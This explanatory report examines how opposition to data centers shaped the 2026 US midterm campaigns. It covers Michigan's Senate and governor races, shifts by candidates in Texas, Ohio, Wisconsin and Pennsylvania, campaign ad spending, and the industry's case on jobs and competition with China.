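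Whitmer argued that companies would build data centers somewhere regardless. She said in E&E News' *A ‘sleeping giant’ in Michigan politics* that the question was whether Michigan could "benefit from these jobs" while upholding its environmental laws. She warned that other states would accept similar projects with less oversight.

On July 15 Whitmer announced a proposal meant to make data centers pay the full cost of their construction and operation, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Gov. Whitmer proposes new data center safeguards for Michigan* (2026). It included a pledge for developers to pay for upgrades to the electricity system and not to harm water supplies. The pledge was voluntary, so it did little for residents who had just watched Saline Township lose, but it showed that even the industry's most powerful supporter in Michigan thought the existing safeguards looked inadequate.

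### The candidates for governor

Whitmer could not run again. Around the beginning of February Bridge Michigan set out where the candidates to replace her stood.

| Candidate | Party | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jocelyn Benson | Democrat | Welcome data centers that limit water use and lower energy costs |
| Chris Swanson | Democrat | Make developers pay for infrastructure and set money aside in case they abandon a project |
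| John James | Republican | Local control, transparency, and old industrial sites before farmland |
| Mike Cox | Republican | Local control; developers build their own power plants |
| Perry Johnson | Republican | End the tax break and nondisclosure agreements |
| Aric Nesbitt | Republican | No subsidies; data centers supply their own power and have American owners |
| Tom Leonard | Republican | One-year statewide moratorium; repeal the tax break |
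| Ralph Rebandt | Republican | Statewide pause; ban nondisclosure agreements |
| Anthony Hudson | Republican | Stop new projects throughout the state |
| Mike Duggan | Independent | One statewide standard for where data centers can go |

House and a colleague had questioned ten candidates, and she said some were "walking on eggshells" while others forcefully rejected data centers. None wanted to welcome the industry without conditions. The candidates who wanted to halt construction were all Republicans, the reverse of the pattern in Congress. Leonard and Hudson made opposition central to their campaigns and spoke at local meetings around the state. Leonard also disliked Michigan's clean energy law and said he didn't want a state "full of data centers and solar farms".

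Benson, Michigan's secretary of state and the leading Democrat, had a family tie to the Saline Township project. Her husband, Ryan Friedrichs, was a vice president at Related Companies, whose subsidiary was developing the site, and he had handled public engagement for the project. After a conservative news outlet reported on his role, her campaign said he would stay out of any project before the state if she became governor. By late March he had moved to a job at Related that did not involve Michigan.

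In December 2025 she vowed to ban data centers that use the state's water and raise electricity costs. Weeks later her spokesperson called investment in data centers "a great thing for our people and our economy". The positions are compatible if developers can meet her conditions, but they appeal to different audiences.

Miami Herald's *Michigan gubernatorial candidates pitch solutions to data center unrest* (2026) describes an April 23 forum where five of her rivals discussed the subject. Cox, a former attorney general, now encouraged communities that did not want data centers to adopt moratoria. Swanson, a county sheriff, wanted to divide the state into tiers by how open each area was to development. Johnson asked about Benson's husband. Leonard did not attend because he had quit the race that morning.

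*Jocelyn Benson* (Schuster, 2026) reported in July that Benson was campaigning on the cost of living, but voters kept asking about data centers. She told them that "none of my family is profiting from data centers". Benson and James, a member of Congress who became the Republican nominee, argued over data centers in October, according to CBS News' *Michigan gubernatorial candidates clash over data centers ahead of midterm election* (2026). James had called the state's approach "crazy" and wanted to overhaul the agency that administers the tax break, but he also described data centers as one tool for diversifying Michigan's economy.

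### The Democratic primary for senator

Three Democrats were competing for retiring Senator Gary Peters's seat: Abdul El-Sayed, a former public health director; Mallory McMorrow, a state senator; and Haley Stevens, a member of Congress. In December 2025 The 'Gander (2025), a Michigan news site, asked each of them about data centers and AI. All three wanted rules, but none wanted to keep data centers out. El-Sayed said data centers "can bring good union jobs if they're done right". Mike Rogers, a former congressman and the leading Republican, did not reply.

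El-Sayed released a detailed plan on January 8, before any other candidate in the race. His "terms of engagement" set out eight demands, listed in The ‘Gander's *Abdul El-Sayed releases plan to rein in data center expansion in Michigan* (2026):

- Data centers pay for their own energy, with no costs passed on to households or small businesses.
- Residents have a meaningful role in approving projects.
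- Developers make enforceable commitments to improve the power grid's reliability.
- Companies face penalties if promised local jobs do not appear.
- Facilities use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water.
- Developers sign binding agreements to fund local improvements.
- Utilities cannot use data center demand to get around clean energy laws.
- Every agreement includes penalties for breaking it.

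The demand about clean energy responds to a provision of Michigan's climate law that lets fossil fuel power plants stay open if the state would otherwise run short of capacity. A few hyperscale data centers could create that shortage.

El-Sayed told Planet Detroit (2026), an environmental news site, that the plan could guide both local boards and federal law. He thought a federal law was necessary because small townships cannot move as fast as large corporations. He also said Congress was unlikely to pass one until Donald Trump left office.

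The plan attracted interest on the right. A commentator at RedState (2026), a conservative site, regretted that the first candidate to center a campaign on data centers was a Democrat but found his focus on their effects "worth considering". That slightly overstated the role of data centers in El-Sayed's campaign, since he talked at least as much about health care and corporate money. He linked data centers to corporate money by pointing out that he took no donations from utilities. The utility DTE was the largest donor to McMorrow's 2022 campaign and had also given to Stevens.

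McMorrow followed in late March with a plan called "Data Centers Done Right". It resembled El-Sayed's on costs and penalties, and it added a federal ban on nondisclosure agreements between developers and local governments. Data centers would also have to get at least 90 percent of their projected electricity from renewable sources. McMorrow had voted for the tax break, and in 2023 she had herself signed a nondisclosure agreement to learn about possible development deals. El-Sayed criticized her tax vote in a debate on May 28.

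Stevens focused on electricity bills and union jobs. She had introduced a bill to strip federal funding from private utilities that raise rates within a year of their last increase. Michigan utilities already have to wait 12 months between requests, so that provision would have changed little there. Utilities that raised rates in the second or third year would also lose funding, unless they cut their executives' pay by twice the percentage of the increase.

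In June none of the three told Planet Detroit that they supported a moratorium, even though a majority of likely Democratic primary voters opposed data centers near their homes. Chris Gilmer-Hill of the Michigan Environmental Justice Coalition suggested that candidates were afraid of alienating unions. The endorsements partly support this. The Utility Workers Union backed McMorrow and a local ironworkers' union backed Stevens, and both unions belong to a group that promotes data centers. The United Auto Workers, which does not belong to the group, endorsed El-Sayed. But he did not back a moratorium either, so fear of losing an endorsement cannot be the whole explanation.

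McMorrow suspended her campaign on July 5. In a debate two days later, El-Sayed repeated his terms and said officials should be able to shut down data centers that break them. Stevens wanted the companies to pay their own utility bills and "their fair share" of taxes, but also wanted Michigan to be at the forefront of innovation. Both would have allowed data centers that covered their costs, so they differed less than the campaign suggested.

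El-Sayed won the primary on August 4. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) called it a narrow win and noted that data centers had not been the centerpiece of his campaign. The two candidates also disagreed about Israel, universal health care and abolishing the federal immigration enforcement agency, and groups affiliated with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent close to $30 million to help Stevens. Given these other factors, the result cannot show how many votes El-Sayed won because of the data center issue.

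Tyler Simko, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, warned before the vote that any effect would be uneven. For people with a data center proposed in their neighborhood, "it may be the single most important issue," he said in *Michigan Senate primary puts data center politics to the test* (Cama, 2026). A statewide total combines those people with millions who live nowhere near a proposed site.

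The primary in the 7th Congressional District, around Lansing, came closer to a test. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, wanted a national moratorium on data centers and beat two more moderate Democrats. He told Keith that he had not planned to campaign on the issue, but that developers had proposed four data centers in the district since he entered the race and voters kept raising them. In his victory speech, he said that if you don't take money from Silicon Valley, "you can fight hard for a federal moratorium," according to E&E News' *Data center foes win big in Tuesday’s primaries*. *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* (Perkins, 2026) reported that opponents of data centers also won primaries for the state legislature.

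### Whether El-Sayed wanted a halt

During the summer, El-Sayed held a rally with local activists in front of the Saline Township site. Keith reported that he sided with state and local officials who wanted to stop approving data centers "until we have federal-level guardrails". But on August 20, Cama (2026) reported in *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* that El-Sayed had not called for a large-scale moratorium.

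Both accounts are accurate. El-Sayed's January plan does not call for a halt, and a developer that met all eight demands could build. In June he did not support a moratorium, and at the end of July he had still not endorsed the national one proposed by Bernie Sanders, who was supporting his campaign. But his words at Saline went further than the plan, because approving nothing until federal rules exist would stop new projects, whether or not the policy is called a moratorium.

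Unlike the Sanders bill, the statement concerned approvals, so it would not have stopped construction at Saline or anywhere else that already had permission. It was also an appeal to local and state officials, not backed by legislation. Taken literally, it implied a wait of at least about two and a half years, because El-Sayed expected no federal law before Trump left office in January 2029. He probably was not proposing a pause that long. The most reasonable reading is that he wanted strict conditions on data centers and, by the summer, also wanted no new approvals until those conditions were law.

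### Rogers's change of position

Rogers was much friendlier to data centers at first. In March he endorsed Trump's AI framework, which asks Congress to speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure while preventing data centers from raising electricity costs. "The choice is simple: lead the charge or fall behind," he said. In July he told a Detroit television station that communities should decide for themselves, and that tax revenue from a data center should go toward lowering its neighbors' tax bills.

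On August 20, 16 days after the primary, a reporter asked Rogers about his policy on data centers. "I think we need to take a pause, probably," he answered. He then told The Detroit News that he opposed a federal ban but wanted a one-year moratorium in Michigan, to last until the state had a fair and transparent approval process. Cama called this a massive shift that set Rogers apart from most Republicans and even many Democrats. El-Sayed responded online with a raised-eyebrow emoji.

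That week the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee sent technology companies a memo warning that data centers were proving toxic in the midterms. The Cook Political Report rated Michigan's Senate race one of only three toss-ups, so Rogers had a strong reason to drop a position that most voters disliked.

For a short time, the Republican nominee had the more explicit moratorium policy. Rogers specified the moratorium's length and location, while El-Sayed had a detailed list of conditions and a remark at a rally. Rogers also gave up little by changing his mind, because the legislature and governor decide whether Michigan has a moratorium, and a US senator has no vote on it.

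### The results in November

El-Sayed beat Rogers in the Senate race (Michigan Public, *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race*, 2026). Benson beat James for governor by nearly 11 points, and Democrats won full control of the legislature (The Mining Journal, *Jocelyn Benson beats John James in Michigan governor’s race*, 2026). Lawrence claimed victory over the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, early on November 4, before the Associated Press had called the race.

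Some observers gave data centers much of the credit. According to technology policy expert Darrell West in Stidolph's *Michigan voters reject data centers in midterm elections* (2026), opposition to them drove Michigan voters to the polls. Sledge's *Lesson From Lansing* (2026) argued that the issue helped Lawrence present himself as a populist rather than an extremist in one of the country's most evenly divided districts, but acknowledged that a national swing toward Democrats also helped him. LAist's *Democrat Abdul El-Sayed defeats Republican Mike Rogers in key Michigan Senate race* (2026) instead treated the Senate race as a test of a left-wing antiestablishment candidate.

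Whatever caused the results, they affect the stalled bills. Whitmer, who promised to veto a repeal, leaves office in January, and Republicans will no longer be able to block a House vote on a moratorium. Edwards and Vrabel (2026) reported in *Future of data centers in question as Midterm Election results slam AI industry* that within two days of the election, state legislators were seeking tougher rules. Allnutt (2026) reported in *What Michigan election results mean for data centers, DTE, clean energy* that environmental groups hoped the Democratic victories would protect the state's climate law and lower energy bills.

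A moratorium is still far from certain. Democrats passed the tax break the last time they controlled both chambers and the governor's office, and Benson campaigned for conditions on data centers, not a halt. A bill that set new conditions on water and electricity costs, or banned nondisclosure agreements, would be much easier for her to sign.

### How much the Senate race can show

El-Sayed's victory is very weak evidence that voters punished support for data centers, because by November neither Senate nominee was campaigning in support of them. A Michigan voter who cared only about stopping data centers could reasonably have picked either man. Rogers promised to support a definite one-year pause, and El-Sayed had opposed the Saline project for longer and took no money from utilities.

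By moving from his March position toward El-Sayed's, Rogers may have avoided losing more votes over data centers. The issue could therefore have had considerable influence even if Michigan's vote totals showed no sign of it.

Rogers's change of position is better evidence than the vote. He endorsed the president's policy in March but opposed it by August, while running in a toss-up race, which suggests that his campaign saw the issue as a real danger. But campaigns can misjudge what voters care about, and a candidate may adopt a position with no downside even if he expects to gain little from it.

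The governor's race suggests that the issue had limited influence on voters. Benson's husband worked for the parent company of the Saline developer. Her opponents and voters raised this connection for months, but she still won by nearly 11 points. She might have won by more without it in a year this good for Democrats. But James was also open to data centers under local control, so voters angry about Saline had no major-party nominee who wanted to stop construction.

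The Republican candidates who had wanted to stop it did badly. Leonard built much of his campaign on the issue and quit in April, more than three months before the primary, and neither Hudson nor Rebandt won the nomination. All three may have failed for ordinary reasons, such as money and name recognition. Their failure still shows that opposition to data centers was not enough to make an otherwise weak statewide campaign succeed, even in a party where 45 percent of voters opposed having one nearby.

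Comparing results within Michigan would give better evidence of the issue's effect than the statewide totals. If the issue changed many votes, Lawrence should have outperformed other Democratic House candidates most in the townships nearest the four proposed sites, and Benson should have done worse around Saline than in similar places elsewhere in Michigan. Precinct results could test both predictions, though a small difference would be hard to separate from the candidates' local popularity.

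## How candidates in other states took up the issue

In November 2025, a year before the midterms, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's five-member, Republican-controlled public service commission. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes the effect of data centers on utility bills as a flashpoint in those races. In 2026, Democrats kept those seats and won a third, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996.

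The commission sets electricity rates, so the election gave voters an unusually direct way to punish officials for high bills. The results cannot show how many voters blamed data centers and how many were simply angry about their bills. In 2026, many candidates in other states campaigned against both data centers and high bills, which they could do without knowing how many voters connected the two.

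### From a complaint to a campaign message

In most of these campaigns, voters brought up data centers, often before the candidate did. A challenger then searched the incumbent's record for help given to the industry and connected it to rising power bills. The incumbent responded by announcing limits. Tax breaks were especially useful to challengers because they could be tied to the particular politicians who had signed or promoted them.

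The message also had to reach people who live nowhere near a proposed site. Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026) that data centers had come to symbolize Silicon Valley's excesses. "Billionaires are building them," she said. Zac McCrary, another Democratic pollster, thought the issue gave his party a rare chance to gain support in rural areas and small towns, where Republicans had dominated.

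### Ohio

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, ran in 2026 for the last two years of the term JD Vance gave up to become vice president. His opponent was Jon Husted, the Republican whom Governor Mike DeWine had appointed to the seat. According to Brookings, Husted had called data centers a tremendous economic opportunity as lieutenant governor, supported tax breaks for them and encouraged towns to build them. Brown spent millions of dollars on summer ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio".

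The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, told AI companies in its August 19 memo that data centers were toxic in the midterms and that data centers, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee wanted the industry to pay for an advertising campaign and warned that a Husted defeat would become "a cautionary lesson" for politicians in other states.

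The memo is weaker evidence than it looks because the committee was asking for money and so had a reason to exaggerate the danger. The request annoyed some Republicans. One operative told Axios that the committee should stop trying to "shake down these tech companies" and start spending what it had already raised from them (*Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*).

Brown won narrowly, leading 48.6 to 46.5 percent with 87 percent of the vote counted, according to Zuckerman and Tobias's *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (2026). Trump had carried the state by 11.2 points two years earlier. Before the vote, David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, gave a different main reason for the close race. "The biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted," he said in Stevenson's *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’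 Senate chances* (2026).

In Ohio's race for governor, both Amy Acton, the Democrat, and Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican, released plans in August that would make data center developers meet tougher standards before they build, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Acton won the election.

### Texas

Texas has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had long helped attract them. In 2015 he signed a law that exempts large data centers from sales and use tax for 20 years. In November 2025 he appeared with Google executives to announce a $40 billion investment and called Texas the "epicenter of AI development".

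Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, gives the dates of Abbott's change of position. On June 30, at a campaign stop in Bullard, Abbott proposed prohibiting AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and said, "We must eliminate the tax break they are getting." In July his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called for a moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passed protections, and said Abbott had created "the Wild West of data centers". Pressure from rural communities probably moved Abbott first, since he opposed the tax break before Hinojosa called for a moratorium, although Axios presented his change of position as a response to her attacks.

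Hinojosa's attacks may have pushed Abbott to take a harder line on data centers. One of her ads opened with someone asking a chatbot why their electric bill was going up, and the chatbot blamed Abbott and data centers. In a campaign video she burned a copy of the tax law. On August 3, Abbott halted the connection of new data centers to the state's grid and ordered an audit of the projects, Kearney and Crooks (2026) reported in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. On September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data centers until the reviews were finished.

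Abbott also had a practical reason to pause. The grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking requests for more than 400 gigawatts from data center projects. That is enough to power about 320 million average households, more than twice the number in the United States. Developers will never build most of it, but regulators had to work out which requests were serious.

In October two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found that the environmental agency's automated filing system was still approving construction permits despite the freeze. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and required paper applications.

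Hinojosa argued that a temporary moratorium ordered by the governor was worth little. Her website called it "a scam" because Abbott would probably lift it on November 4, the day after the election. Abbott lost the election, and on November 13 his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information. The agency was issuing permits again by November 16. One of the first was for a 750-megawatt gas plant to power a data center that SpaceX wants to build at its Starbase site.

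Hinojosa's prediction was off by nine days. ERCOT had received answers from 93 percent of the projects it asked, but it did not plan to publish its findings until December 10, nearly four weeks after Abbott's office acted. The timing makes it hard to believe the freeze was only about the audit. It also shows how easily an executive can undo a concession made during a campaign, and the same risk applies to Hinojosa's promises.

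Clayton Tucker, the Democratic candidate for Texas agriculture commissioner, made data centers a bigger part of his campaign than either candidate for governor did. His two stated aims were to make food and farming affordable and "to protect Texas from data centers". Tucker said that ranchers everywhere he went feared for their dwindling water supplies. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, said rural people had also noticed that politicians who said there was no money for schools were "giving billions to data centers".

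Tucker beat the Republican, Nate Sheets, and became the first Democrat to win the office since 1986. He called his pledge to fight data centers critical to his victory, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). But winners often credit their favorite issue, and Democrats also won the Texas races for governor and senator that night. He will have limited power over data center construction because other state agencies handle grid connections and environmental permits.

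### Republicans attack Democrats in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin

Republicans used the same attack against Democrats who had courted the industry. Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, said in June 2025 that he was "proud" of Amazon's plan to invest $20 billion in data centers there. His Republican challenger in 2026, Stacy Garrity, accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers.

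On August 18, 2026, Shapiro signed an executive order that he described as the "strictest guardrails in the nation", meant to stop "predatory developers". He then ran a television ad calling Garrity the "number one fan of data centers". She had her own ad about "data centers in our backyards", but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that she could afford only a small fraction of his airtime.

Shapiro said he had heard "loud and clear" from Pennsylvanians, and most of them did oppose data centers. He is also a potential 2028 presidential candidate. Garrity's attack was therefore only one of his reasons to change course, and her small advertising budget suggests it was not the main one. Shapiro won a second term.

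Wisconsin provides better evidence of Republican pressure, because its Democratic nominee, David Crowley, resisted the left of his own party before he gave in. At a June debate among six Democrats running for governor, a moderator asked about a one-year moratorium on data center construction, and only Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist in the state legislature, gave a thumbs-up (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026). Hong made the moratorium central to her campaign and narrowly lost the August primary to Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive.

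Republicans had probably expected to face Hong, according to NOTUS's *Data Centers Are Defining the Wisconsin Governor’s Race*. Their nominee, Representative Tom Tiffany, immediately attacked Crowley as too friendly to the industry. An ad called him "Data Center David Crowley" and claimed that "the people building them" were funding his campaign. This referred to donations from construction unions such as the operating engineers, according to Spears (2026) in *Data Centers a Hot Issue As Governor’s Race Takes Off*. Tiffany himself had recently received $5,000 from a lobbyist for the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition.

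Tiffany had changed his mind too. *Wisconsin GOP Candidate Is Exploiting the Data Center Backlash* (Baram, 2026) reports that he called data centers "exciting new technology" in January but by May was promising to repeal the state tax breaks that attract them. Baram reports that Tiffany also tied the issue to renewable energy projects he had opposed for years. Crowley wanted data centers to bring their own clean energy, and Tiffany's campaign said in a press release for a "Protect Our Farmland Tour" that Crowley's plan would destroy at least 100,000 acres.

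Crowley's position shifted several times, as Spears and WisBusiness' *Dem legislative leaders plan new guardrails on data centers* (2026) show.

| Date | Crowley's position |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Wisconsin has an "opportunity" to become an AI and data hub for the whole world |
| June 2026 | Against a one-year moratorium |
| July | Tells one interviewer he would like to repeal the sales-tax exemption, and a newspaper that the state should not automatically end all incentives |
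| August | Data centers should earn any tax break, for example by using only renewable energy and not raising consumers' rates |
| October | For a pause during a state environmental review, and open to signing a repeal of the exemption |

On October 20, two weeks before the election, Crowley called for a pause on data center projects while Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources studied the environmental effects of data centers. The department had just agreed to the study as part of a settlement with the Sierra Club. "I think there should be a pause," Crowley said, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin data center review prompts Crowley to urge temporary halt to projects* (2026).

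The department has until January 2028 to finish. If Crowley took office in January 2027 and held to his statement, the pause could last about a year, the same length as the moratorium he had rejected in June. ABC News attributes the change to pressure from Tiffany. Hong's near-victory must have contributed to it too, since Crowley needed her voters in November.

Tiffany lost to Crowley, and Garrity also lost, but both had helped push their opponents toward tighter limits on data centers. By the end, neither Democrat differed much from their opponent on the issue. Attacking data centers can therefore influence policy even when the candidate who does it loses.

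### Florida and the Republican primaries

Some Republicans campaigned on data centers to win over their own party's voters. In Florida, Representative Byron Donalds spent more than $2 million on a single ad in the primary for governor, promising to "protect" the state from data centers that "jack up utility rates". He presented this as agreement with Trump, whose administration had asked companies to pledge that their data centers would not raise other customers' bills.

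After winning the nomination, Florida's Republican candidate for governor had to explain which data centers he would allow. "I've seen the polling," he said in Naples, Florida, in August, "but leadership isn't just looking at polling." He spoke about competing with other countries in AI, then added that he did not want a data center near his listeners' homes or his own. His Democratic opponent, David Jolly, wanted a moratorium until the state had studied the effects. One of Jolly's first general election ads mentioned data centers and crime in the same sentence. ABC News did not list Florida among the governorships that passed from Republicans to Democrats.

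Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for Wyoming's open House seat on August 18 after running ads that promised to "stop data centers", and he called for a federal ban, according to Axios. His stated aim was closer to Bernie Sanders's than to Trump's.

### How far Republicans could depart from Trump

Republican leaders made little effort to stop candidates from breaking with Trump. Trump said in August that "if a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me", though he added that as a mayor or governor he would want the income. A party official said in the Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026) that the White House had its own message, but candidates should do "what's best for the community". A Republican strategist said the issue was too local for the party to give the same guidance to every candidate.

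The party's Senate committee nonetheless preferred one position, and said in its August memo that voters overwhelmingly favored a Republican who would allow data centers only where residents approve them in a local vote and the centers pay for their own power and water. The memo compared this candidate with a Democrat who wanted to stop all construction and so "cause America to lose the AI race to China".

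That comparison exaggerates the strength of the Republican position. It describes the Republican's position with two popular conditions and the Democrat's with an alarming consequence, and few Democratic nominees wanted to stop construction permanently. Crowley had also said that communities should decide and that data centers should pay their full costs. In a real campaign, many voters would have heard both candidates take nearly the same position.

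Party leaders were more wary of moratoria. In August, House Speaker Mike Johnson campaigned in Michigan with Representative Tom Barrett, whose Democratic challenger supported a national moratorium. Johnson said officials had to account for community concerns, but called a broad moratorium "kind of a dangerous prospect right now". The next day, Barrett began running an ad in which he said he had "stood up to" his own party by voting against tax money for data centers.

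In Texas, Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for senator, endorsed Abbott's pause on grid connections, and Republicans cited him as a good example of how to respond to local concerns. His Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wanted to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, whose cost is rising toward $3.3 billion. Talarico won, but as a US senator he will not vote on state taxes.

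The freedom to dissent was an obvious advantage for Republicans in places like rural Texas, but it left the party without a common defense of the data center buildout its president was promoting. Some Republicans wanted one, including Mark Weaver, a strategist in Ohio, who thought candidates should "speak passionately" about competition with China while insisting on protections for neighbors and taxpayers. The Democratic strategist Jim Manley sarcastically urged Republicans to take that advice.

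### Advertisements and posts

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to ABC News, which cited the ad-tracking firm AdImpact. Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one.

These totals overstate how much campaigns spent on data centers alone, because AdImpact counts an ad under every topic it mentions. An ad about a tax break for data centers counts as both taxation and data centers. WisBusiness reported that campaigns in Wisconsin spent over $29 million on more than 80 ads that mentioned data centers, compared with $92 million on taxation, $54 million on health care and $31 million on crime.

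Data centers ranked fourth among topics in Wisconsin's campaign ads but only ninth among voters' concerns. In the last Marquette Law School poll before the election, 4 percent of voters named data centers as their most important issue, while 48 percent named the cost of living. Campaigns may have misjudged the issue, but a simpler explanation is that most voters agreed with the criticism. In the same poll, 76 percent said that data centers were not worth the costs, up from 55 percent a year earlier. An attack that most voters agree with is useful even if few of them rank the subject first, particularly when the ad connects it to the cost of living. These figures do not show whether the ads changed votes.

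The Washington Post analyzed what candidates wrote online about data centers from 2024 to 2026 and found that their comments went from mostly positive to significantly negative. According to Brookings, both parties shifted, but Republicans were more negative than Democrats. The candidates complained about electricity costs, land use, water and the lack of jobs.

The Post's analysis measures the tone of posts rather than spending, so it does not necessarily conflict with the advertising totals, in which Democrats were far ahead. It also appeared by August, before the most expensive part of the campaign. A post costs nothing, so a Republican running in a rural district can harshly criticize a local project without planning a campaign around it. Democrats had more reason to pay for ads because Republicans held the White House and Congress, and the president supported the industry.

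### The winning governors

Data Center Watch reviewed the positions of candidates who won races for governor and Congress. The Associated Press had called 34 of the 36 governor's races by November 6, and 32 of the winners supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, ABC News reported. Twelve supported a ban or moratorium. The races in Kansas and Alaska were still undecided, and Ruddock expected candidates who had called for a moratorium to win both.

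The figure of 32 is better evidence of how candidates adapted than of whom voters chose. In Ohio and Wisconsin both nominees wanted tighter rules, and both Michigan nominees had their own conditions, so either winner would have counted toward the 32. The 12 are more informative because many Democrats and most Republicans had avoided backing a moratorium for most of the year. Even within this group, commitments could differ widely. Crowley, for example, told voters in October that he supported a pause, but only during a particular study.

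Many of the winners will need help from the other party. Democrats gained full control of state government in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan, but not in Texas, Ohio, Georgia or Iowa, where they also replaced Republican governors. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, campaigned for a statewide pause on data centers, and Republican legislators' opposition to data centers could matter more to her plans than her own platform.

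Maine may offer the quickest route to a state moratorium. Hannah Pingree, who will succeed Janet Mills as governor, has called for a pause. Legislators would have to pass a new bill with a later end date than the one Mills vetoed.

In Wisconsin, the Democrats who will run the legislature have already rejected Crowley's most ambitious position, a moratorium on data centers. Greta Neubauer, the incoming Assembly speaker, whose district includes a large Microsoft data center, said of a moratorium, "That's not the frame we're in right now." Dianne Hesselbein, the incoming Senate majority leader, does not favor one either. Labor unions support the projects, and Democrats do not want to lose the unions' backing.

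According to *New Democratic Leadership Eyes Wisconsin Data Center Regulations* (Kertscher, 2026), two narrower measures have a better chance in Wisconsin. One would ban nondisclosure agreements for data centers. Officials in at least five communities have signed such agreements, as has a state agency. Crowley and Hesselbein both support a ban, and André Jacque, a departing Republican senator, pushed for one earlier. Mark Spreitzer, a Democratic senator, would still let companies protect trade secrets but not "hide the existence" of a project.

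The other measure would repeal the sales-tax exemption. State analysts estimate that the exemption will cost Wisconsin $1.5 billion in tax revenue from construction between 2024 and 2028, plus $369 million a year once the data centers are operating. Crowley supported full repeal by the end of the campaign, but since winning he has deferred to legislative leaders, who have not committed themselves. Hesselbein wants to start from an earlier Democratic bill that would keep the exemption for data centers that get at least 70 percent of their power from renewable sources. Crowley has also discussed requiring projects to disclose more about their water and energy use and to have community support before they can proceed.

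The governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia have barred state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements for data centers, without waiting for their legislatures to act. Delaware passed a law with a similar ban that also covers counties and cities.

Tucker plans to begin studies of hyperscale data centers on his first day as Texas agriculture commissioner, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New Texas Agriculture Commissioner promises data center impact studies on day one* (2026). The studies would cover water, energy and the effects of pollution on crops, livestock and people, and he plans to publish the results. He has called for "truly independent" research. But he also said that data centers would automate away far more jobs than they create and that AI itself "might be the real problem", so the industry is unlikely to accept his findings as neutral.

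Hinojosa has softened her tone since the election but has not withdrawn her promises. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN, adding that she hated how they were taking advantage of Texas. She wants laws that would require union labor, ban nondisclosure agreements, end subsidies, protect households from higher power and water costs, and give communities a say over sites.

She takes office on January 19, 2027, a week after the legislature convenes. Most bills it passes in the spring would not take effect until September 1, so a moratorium lasting until then would run for more than seven months. She can replace Abbott's directives immediately and choose who chairs the utility commission and the environmental agency. Repealing the tax exemption may be easier than she expected, because 23 state senators support repeal, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the finance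 committee.

Abbott's decision to resume permits may leave Hinojosa less room to compromise with developers. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expected it to strengthen Democrats' demands for a firm stand, which would make an early deal less likely.

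## The case for data centers made by Trump and the industry

Trump and the industry argued that the United States needs data centers to stay ahead of China in AI, and that the centers bring communities jobs, tax revenue and new factories. They also promised that households would not pay for the electricity. That promise was the hardest to defend because electricity rates had been rising for several years.

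### China, jobs and taxes

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told Portuondo in December 2025 that "AI is either going to be won by us or China." He said the companies had the money to build and lacked only the energy. In March, Trump argued in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) that without data centers at home, Americans would come to rely on foreign industries.

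This argument works better against a national moratorium than a county one. If one county in Nebraska refuses a project, the developer can build it elsewhere and the country loses very little. Several hundred refusals could matter much more, because five companies alone expected to spend over $700 billion on American data centers in 2026 (Levy 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*). Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, said a national halt "risks rationing access to digital services" and would make the country less competitive (quoted in *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, Philadelphia Inquirer, March).

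The jobs are mostly in construction. Levy reported that leaders of the building trades unions say their membership is growing faster than they have ever seen, and that technology companies are spending millions of dollars on training. Union members also come to town meetings to answer residents' complaints, which executives rarely do.

The industry's own numbers are much harder to assess. *Pro-AI Data Center Group Spending At Least $2.54M on TV Ads* (Donnelly and Takver, 2026) describes an ad claiming that data centers had brought Ohio more than $40 billion in investment and over 95,000 jobs. Few of those can be permanent jobs inside data centers. At Bommarito's figure of 50 to 150 permanent workers per hyperscale building, 95,000 jobs would require at least 630 buildings. Most are probably in construction or at suppliers. Construction jobs end when a building is finished, although successive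 projects in a region can employ electricians for years.

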